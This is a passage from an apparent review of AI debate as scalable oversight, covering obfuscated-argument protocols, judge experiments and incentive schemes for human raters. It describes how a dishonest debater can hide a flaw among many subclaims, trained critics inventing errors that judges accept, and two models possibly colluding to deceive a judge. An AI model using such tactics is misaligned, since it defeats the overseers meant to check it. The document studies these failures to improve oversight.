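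Keeping score also helped with uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob honestly reports 98% while Alice reports 99.99%. If the report closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins 98 times in 100. The team therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. Under this rule, Alice gains a little when the claim is true but loses so much when it is false that exaggerating lowers her expected score.

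### One false claim among 1,024

None of these fixes helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the error is. Bob won the debate about counting primes because he always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted, but he wouldn't know where to find the error in an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,024 subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob has a separate reason for knowing that the conclusion is wrong. If the judge checks 20 subclaims at random, the chance of finding the false one is 20 in 1,024, or about 2%. An even chance would take 512 checks. It doesn't help to have Bob repeatedly split the subclaims in half and pick the half with the false one. Ten picks would narrow 1,024 subclaims to one, but Bob has to guess each time, and the chance that all ten guesses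 are right is 1 in 1,024.

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To support a false conclusion F, she picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She can defend each claim similarly, using another statement of uncertain truth. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them.

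The judge can't just reject long arguments that an opponent doubts, because the judge sees almost the same thing when Alice's conclusion is true. The 20 claims check out, and the opponent says there must be an error somewhere. That doubt can sound reasonable. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each claim, and errors are independent, the chance that all 1,024 are true is only about 36%.

RSA-2048, a large number used in cryptography, is a less artificial example. Tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A liar can say that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could always tell which, he could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range.

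The OpenAI team reported in 2020 that it could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying, which suggests that the strategy is fairly general rather than specific to cryptography. But the team didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and sometimes the honest debater found the argument suspicious but couldn't explain why to the judge. The team concluded that judges could rely on two kinds of argument, those small enough for random checks to find an error and those robust enough to stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. Later protocols build on one or the other.

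### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide an error in a part she hasn't written, and Bob can find an error with about as much work as Alice spent producing the argument. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their jobs with limited computation.

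People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

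This works only if small errors in such estimates have a limited effect on the final answer. The paper measures this effect with a number K. If no estimate is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. K is low when the final answer is an average of many people's answers, but very high when it depends on whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing one answer reverses the result.

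The number of human judgments grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. The paper describes this as a constant amount of human judgment when K is fixed, but even with K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the judge would still have to notice differences of 1/600. Ordinary polling arithmetic suggests that estimating a probability near one half that precisely takes roughly 90,000 answers.

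Writing out the argument may be the bigger burden. A programmer under these rules would have to explain every part of a program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, a version people can judge may be far too long to write. Debaters then have to explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation a problem again.

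### Putting a probability on every claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the shorter, branching debate but gives the job of finding errors to Alice, the prover. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

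In the false argument with 1,024 subclaims, Bob gives every subclaim a probability of 99.9% instead of searching for the error. This means that he thinks about one of them is false but can't tell which. Alice can't tell either, so she can't expect to prove him wrong on any particular subclaim. Under the rules, Bob wins if neither debater can locate a flaw. The paper proves that Bob doesn't need much more computing than Alice uses to find probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth.

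The same tactic works against a true argument of this form. Alice may know that all 1,024 subclaims are true, but Bob can still give each one a probability of 99.9%. She can object only that each estimate is a tenth of a percentage point too low, and human judgment is rarely that precise, so Bob wins when he should lose.

The stability assumption excludes these arguments. It requires that small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims have no large effect on whether the conclusion is true. Suppose Alice instead offers 100 tests of a program, and her conclusion holds if more than half of them are sound. If all 100 are sound, Bob can make the conclusion look false only by lowering their average probability to about 50%. Alice can then easily find a test whose probability he has set far too low.

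An honest Alice needs only one stable way to break down her claim, and training should teach her to look for it. If she can't find one, she loses even though she is right. A dishonest Alice still loses on average, so giving up stability makes the method less useful without making it accept more falsehoods.

The first version of the guarantee, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Even in the revision, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and he may lose on some questions as long as he does well on average.

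### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion depends too delicately on them, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and they debate it in the same way until they reach a question the judge can answer.

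Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 90 published papers on it are correct and support it. She lists 60 such papers. If her conclusion is false, there are at most 45, so at least 15 of the papers on her list are mistakes. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, without having read any of them, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. If she had listed 50 out of 99, one mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

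The paper measures this fragility with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob picks a subclaim at random. With the best choice of probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, whichever false subclaims Alice used to reach a false conclusion. For 60 papers out of 90, ρ is 4. For 50 out of 99 it is 50, and for an argument that needs all 1,024 subclaims it is 1,024. A limit on ρ therefore rules out the obfuscated argument above and any honest argument of the same form.

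Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to know which are false. His strategy is the same whatever Alice does. So honesty is each debater's best strategy against any opponent and on every question, which improves on prover-estimator debate, where the guarantee holds only on average. According to the paper, training should find such strategies more reliably, but it reports no training experiment.

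### How much human judgment is enough

A single debate under the 2026 rules catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch the error with 95% probability, each ending in one human judgment. If every claim had 90 subclaims, reading the whole tree would take 90³, or 729,000, judgments. The number of debates needed still rises quickly with depth, and ten levels would take about three million.

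The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together need to consult at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. In the three-level example, being right 90% of the time takes at least 52 judgments. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so consulting it is the only way to learn the answer to a question. Doing better would require using some structure in how people judge, or perhaps some weakness in Alice.

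This limit doesn't necessarily apply to the number of people a company has to hire. In the theory, debaters can predict human answers accurately, and each prediction counts as a consultation. In principle, Bob could do most of the search himself and then ask a person about the one false claim he found. According to the paper, doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's work to a single question in this way, but only if the debaters work through the entire tree, which is usually impractical.

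Other 2026 work, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes Bob, and a single AI proves to the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. One version of their method requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If the result stays the same when any 1% of them are wrong, for example, ρ is at most about 100. Another version requires human answers to follow a simple algebraic pattern, which seems unlikely for most questions that need human judgment. Both versions also need the whole computation specified at the start, whereas debaters can break up a problem as they go.

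In all these counts, the human answers are the standard of truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement between people but leaves open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some questions.

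## What experiments show about judges in debates

Experimenters can test a judge by showing the judge debates about questions they know the answers to and counting how often the judge is right. To tell whether debate helps, some studies compare the result with that of a judge working alone. Others compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would score 50%.

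### Grading a stronger model's work

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests judges on the task they would have in training, deciding whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, which is the same model in another role, says why it agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is a form of consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The proposer picks its own answer in both conditions, so this form of consultancy never makes it defend an answer it would reject.

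The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Every judge was worse at the task than the model it judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

Accuracy overstates how well a judge performs if it approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75% even though it has caught no errors. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages a score for handling correct solutions (0.86 in this example) with a score for handling incorrect ones (zero here). This judge gets 0.43. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the critic added to each judge's score.

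| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

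Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution reinforces whatever reasoning produced it.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that gap doesn't explain why only three judges benefited. Elasky and colleagues found two other differences. In the successful pairings, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its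 own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. These explanations need testing on other models, because they come from comparing five pairings after the fact and the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94–99% of the time with a judge who saw the whole debate. A developer who wants one label per answer could therefore end the debate after the critic's opening statement.

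This experiment differed greatly from the branching arguments in the theory of debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win. The experiment therefore mostly supports getting a competent second opinion. It's unclear whether that opinion would stay as useful if the critic were trained, since the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues received more reward for objecting and almost stopped conceding.

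### Human judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

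Each participant chose between two statements, for instance that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or that it only funded exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The table shows the three conditions in which people judged alone, with group sizes that are inferred from the published percentages.

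| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.61% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Only the gain from debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Its size is uncertain because that group started unusually low, at 41.3%, while the other groups started close to the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. If people in the debate group had reconsidered their answers at random, their score would have risen toward 50% without any help from the arguments. After the debate they scored about nine points higher than the consultancy group, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

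The second row shows whether a correction carries over to a related question that wasn't debated. For example, someone might read the debate about US policy and then answer whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. The result of 58.43% isn't significantly better than guessing, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over because this result is close to the 57.61% for people who answered the debated question. But the data are also compatible with a gap of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

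Pooling judgments helped more than discussing them. The researchers combined the answers of small groups after the fact, giving more weight to confident members. These combined answers were right 45.83% of the time before the debate and 65.28% after it. When groups instead talked for a few minutes after reading a debate, their members' accuracy fell slightly, from 62.99% to 62.20%. Confident judges were also right more often. Of those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of all the judges in that analysis.

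A larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar advantage for debate on a more divisive subject. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They considered questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, and could question the debaters and the consultant, all played by GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

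Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not significant). Yet debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference came from consultancy, where the single adviser lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised skeptics' by five. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than 448 separate people would.

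Both studies recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and varied what the judges heard, not how they were paid.

### Judges that are models

Developers can't ask a person to judge every debate in a training run, so they also need to know whether debate helps model judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results, although the title of their paper says that it doesn't help. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this could be chance, and three other large commercial models barely changed. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

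The large models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Even after its accuracy declined, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer people over models on these questions.

To make the model judges more like people with false beliefs, the researchers also told them what to believe about each topic, and half of these beliefs were false. The judges' accuracy started near 50%, and debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.86% for GPT-4o but did little for the others. The researchers had also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so it's hard to tell whether a judge that changed its answer had been persuaded or was following that instruction more closely than the first.

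Adding copies of the same model to a panel of judges may just repeat that model's mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, accuracy fell from 48.96% to 44.04%. In three-judge panels of copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The right answer spread more easily in panels that mixed different models and personas, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.26% to 64.29%.

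### Information that the judge lacks

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they didn't have. The early experiments guaranteed this by letting debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in the consultancies with a human adviser occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point to that evidence.

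*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive. The benefit shrank when judges could read the story being debated, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding relevant passages for them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge's main disadvantage was being a weaker model. Judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

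Later work has filled two gaps. Michael and colleagues used judges who had no strong opinion at the start, whereas the studies from 2025 and 2026 deliberately included people with false beliefs. An experiment by Elasky and colleagues on programming and puzzles found that debate can help a judge who sees the whole problem, provided the critic is good enough and the judge checks the critic's claims.

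### When the debaters outgrow the judge

If debate is to supervise future models, it has to keep working as the gap between debater and judge widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model gets one rating for its skill as a judge, J, and another for its skill as a debater, D. The judge's chance of winning, by reaching the right verdict against a debater who wants the wrong one, is

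P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and a judge 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at fooling judges. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. Two other sets of questions gave a similar pattern. On the remaining one, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role.

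They then used these trends to estimate how well supervision would work in a chain, where a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted judge of the next. For a final model 400 points above the first judge in general ability, debate succeeded in an estimated 51.7% of cases with the best number of steps. The estimates for the three other games they studied, including one about finding sabotage hidden in computer code, ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%.

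Still, a method that fails almost half the time would not be enough to supervise a dangerous system, and the success rate falls further as the gap grows. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Advisers who may agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the debaters should be opponents. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then chose the final answer.

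Working alone, the judges were right 19.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after collaboration. They were right 57.0% of the time when the two models wrote separate arguments without seeing each other's, so on average, debate was worse than no exchange between the models. With stronger judges, debate beat collaboration by about three points.

The judge had almost no role in the collaborative condition. The advisers agreed on 607 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer on 605 of them. Asking only the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% correct answers, slightly more than the whole procedure. Advisers can also persuade each other to abandon correct answers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judges answered about 38% correctly after the advisers collaborated and 57% when the advisers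 argued separately.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to be truthful and acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. Their result is therefore relevant to getting advice from models that people already trust, but as a training signal it would reward two models for agreeing with each other, whether or not their answer was true.

### Accurate judges that reward lying

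Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure of supervision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge who lets the AI choose which answer to argue for and always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. A weak judge who tried to weigh the arguments might well be less accurate. But the trusting judge provides no supervision, because a model that started lying would receive just as much reward.

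The choice of advisers can change the result in a more ordinary consultancy too. Based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Average accuracy was 60% because consultants argued for a falsehood about half the time. If they had argued for the truth 80% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been about 75%, higher than the 70.1% for debate, even though the judges would have been no better at telling truth from falsehood.

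Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid this problem with their comparison of the rewards for honesty and lying, which they call the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model (the agent) argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. In the earlier example of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the model does better arguing for the true answer, but it can still persuade the judge of the false one 60% of the time. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

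In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent takes. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.8 must then give the falsehood 0.2, and the difference in log probability rises to about 1.39. In this case, more accurate judgments mean a stronger incentive for honesty. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for debate, but comparing it with accuracy under consultancy causes problems.

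The COVID-19 experiment can be roughly rescored this way, using the share of sessions each side won in place of the judge's probability. In consultancy, the truth won 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and the falsehood won 63% of the time when the consultant argued for that, a log difference of about 0.29. In debate, the truth won 70% of the time and the falsehood 30%, a log difference of about 0.85. Debate therefore gave models more reason to argue for the truth, and this comparison doesn't depend on how often consultants happen to be right.

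Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the difference for several methods. They replaced logarithms with squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The highest possible value on their scale is 2, so the results can't be compared with the 0.29 above.

| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided judge) | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
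| An adviser who answers the judge's questions (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The judge did much worse with consultancy than with a single argument, despite being able to ask questions, probably because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to persuade the judge of a wrong answer. Debate improved modestly on the judge working alone. Based on the scores, the judge assigned the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate with simultaneous turns. Two extra turns of debate made no significant difference.

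These scores come from the same 100 school mathematics questions and weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) as the earlier test of simplified RLHF. A model generated the wrong answers, and some debaters had a calculator while the judge didn't. Such easy questions leave little to argue about, which may explain why longer debates didn't help. The results are also averages, but a model that can cause serious harm needs only a few successful lies.

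### Models that lie because someone asked them to

In most of these experiments, the models lied because the researchers told them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the results therefore depend on how well current models can imitate dishonesty. Models trained to be truthful may lie badly, which would make debate look more reliable than it is. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to stick to one overall position, because two truthful models might otherwise drift toward the same view and express it in different words.

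Assigning a model to lie also can't show whether it would choose to lie when rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues studied this by instructing Alice, the model that writes solutions, to give wrong answers and then training it with debate. At first Alice complied, though it sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction. By the end of training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it. Training did not have the same effect on Bob, the critic. When the researchers told both models to mislead and also weakened the judge, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

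Researchers need questions with known answers to score the judge, but a developer with those answers could train on them directly, without a debate. Debate is meant for problems such as evaluating a research plan, where a hidden assumption may matter more than any single checkable step. Elasky and colleagues think a critic could help with such problems too, but they tested only programs and puzzles, whose answers a computer can check.

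Few studies train models on judges' verdicts, and those that do may measure different things. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about stories hidden from the judge, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The researchers assigned the sides, so the experiment could show that training made debates more informative, but not that it made models choose better answers. Kenton and colleagues let one debater, Alice, choose its own answers, so they could measure whether those answers improved.

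Full training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated it in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favored those that did best with the judge. Selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, but raised it when there was one.

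Favoring the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, even though competition between the two sides is supposed to improve debate. The main test used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. Selecting critiques also can't produce anything the model wasn't already likely to write, whereas training can gradually teach it new ways to fool a judge.

The judge may limit what training can achieve. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues based Bob's rewards on the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when it was rewarded for doing so. But it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too erratic or too hard to change.

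## Paying raters for accurate and honest judgments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 human judges, selected for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In 25% of the debates these judges got wrong, they had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The honest debater's poor choice of quotes contributed more often (67%), but an employer can at least try to reduce the judges' own errors by paying them to read carefully.

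Economists would treat the rater as a paid agent who works only as hard as the pay makes worthwhile and reports whatever earns the most. Real raters are also motivated by pride and curiosity, but this simpler model still helps distinguish payment schemes that encourage care and honesty from those that rely on goodwill.

### What care is worth to the rater

Suppose a rater who skims picks the right answer 60% of the time and a careful one 80%. Being careful takes time and effort worth c dollars to the rater, and the employer pays a bonus of b dollars for each correct verdict. A rater who skims then gains 0.6b on average and a careful one gains 0.8b − c, so being careful is worthwhile only if 0.2b exceeds c. With flat pay, b is zero, so a careful rater is worse off than one who skims, however high the wage. The threat of dismissal can work like a bonus, but only if the employer can tell which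 raters were careless.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that did pay for accuracy. Judges earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus $0.50 if they sided with the debater who accused the real culprit in a story. With the accuracies above, judging carefully would have earned a judge 10 cents more on average. At the base rate of $18 an hour, 10 cents pays for 20 seconds of extra reading. The researchers also made judges spend a minimum time on each turn, and they excluded 31 of the 400 people from the analysis for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

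The bonus an employer needs to pay also depends on how much care improves accuracy. If a question is so hard that careful reading raises accuracy only from 60% to 62%, the condition becomes 0.02b > c, and the bonus has to be ten times as large. Scalable oversight is largely about questions this hard. If care doesn't improve accuracy, no bonus is large enough to satisfy the condition.

### Paying for an honest probability

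A verdict alone doesn't show how sure the rater is, so raters can be asked for a probability instead. But paying them in proportion to the probability they gave the correct answer rewards exaggeration. A rater who is 70% sure of an answer expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the maximum payment for reporting 70%, and 70% of the maximum for claiming certainty.

Proper scoring rules remove this temptation. Let q be the probability a rater reports that a claim is true. The quadratic rule deducts (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. The logarithmic rule deducts −ln q if it is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The table shows the expected loss for a rater who is 70% sure.

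| Reported probability | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

Honesty is best whatever the rater believes. If p is the believed probability, the expected quadratic loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on the rater's belief, and the second is zero only when the rater reports that belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which also peaks at q = p.

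A scoring rule rewards care too, though less strongly than a plain bonus. If the employer pays $1 minus the quadratic loss, an honest rater who skims and is 60% sure expects to lose 24 cents, while one who reads carefully and is 80% sure expects to lose 16. Careful reading therefore raises the rater's expected pay by 8 cents, compared with 20 cents under a $1 bonus for a correct verdict. The employer has to make the stakes two and a half times as large to motivate the same effort, but gets an honest probability in return.

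*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* scored its judges with a logarithmic rule and deducted 0.05 points for each extra round of debate. Judges roughly broke even on an extra round if it raised the probability they assigned to the right answer from 80% to 83%. A chart showed them what they would score if either answer proved correct. But the scores counted only toward a leaderboard, and judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored.

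Both rules assume that raters want the highest average payment, but many people would accept a lower average for a steadier income. If the payment is $1 minus the quadratic loss, a rater who is 70% sure gets either 91 or 51 cents by reporting honestly, and a guaranteed 75 cents by reporting 50%. If the rater's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, the rater does best by reporting about 65%. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize, so that a better score raises the chance of winning.

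Raters may also care what the model learns. If a rater is 70% sure but gains the equivalent of 0.2 cents from each percentage point added to the report, their best report under the same payment is 80%. Multiplying the payment by ten reduces the exaggeration from ten points to one, but the employer rarely knows how much the rater cares about what the model learns.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies how to deter raters from misreporting their preferences to steer a model. It avoids using payments because they are often impractical. For example, if three raters score an answer 4, 5 and 9, the third can raise the average by exaggerating to 10, but the median stays at 5. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a tradeoff between removing the incentive to misreport and the quality of the finished model.

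### Checking a few answers

Employers need raters because they don't know every answer, but they might be able to settle a few questions at great expense. Auditing 5% of tasks at random and multiplying the bonus by 20 leaves the average incentive unchanged, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. A $0.50 bonus for each correct verdict becomes $10 for each correct verdict on an audited task. The same method works with scoring rules. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that honest reporting remains the best strategy even when a check is unlikely.

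Checking fewer tasks makes pay less predictable, though. On 100 tasks, a rater with 80% accuracy expects $40 in bonuses whether the employer checks all of them or only five. If the employer checks all 100, the total will usually fall within a few dollars of $40. If it checks five, about 6% of such raters will get $20 or less.

The method also requires that raters can't guess which tasks the employer will audit, and that the audited tasks resemble the rest. Otherwise raters can be careful only on the audited tasks. Many employers use "golden questions", test items with known answers mixed in with ordinary work. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of golden questions among 90 raters on Prolific. Some contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option", and others were ordinary comparisons on which a reward model was highly confident.

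Raters who passed every test question disguised as an ordinary item did better on the rest of their work than those who failed at least one. The gap was smaller for obvious test questions, so disguised ones are better for identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show that paying for correct answers to them makes raters more careful. Choosing the clearest comparisons for these questions also leaves out the difficult ones, where care may matter most.

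Adding test items reduces the uncertainty about who earns the bonus only slowly, because raters can adjust their effort. If the pass mark stays fixed as items are added, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass and can ease off until passing is in doubt again. To prevent this, the employer has to set the mark close to the score that the effort it wants would produce, so some raters who work exactly that hard will still miss the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that with n test items, the variance in who passes can shrink only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if raters' effort never changed. Raters who dislike risk need extra pay to accept this uncertainty.

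None of this works for the anonymous users who click thumbs up or down, because developers can't test them or put them under contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes estimating each user's reliability from known performance gaps between models, then filtering or weighting their feedback accordingly.

### Paying raters to predict one another

When nobody can check any answers, an employer can still compare raters with each other. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match, which rewards guessing what most people will say. Lehmann gives the example of labeling a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognizes the species does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know which kind it is.

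Peer prediction, the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, uses a rater's report to predict how likely a second rater is to report a flaw, and pays the first rater according to how accurate that prediction proves. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are sound and 10% are flawed, and a careful rater classifies either kind correctly 80% of the time. A rater who sees a flaw should put the probability that a second rater reports one at only 38%, because the first may be mistaken. Paying for agreement would therefore encourage the first rater to say "sound" even after seeing a flaw. But a rater who sees no flaw should put that probability lower, at 22%.

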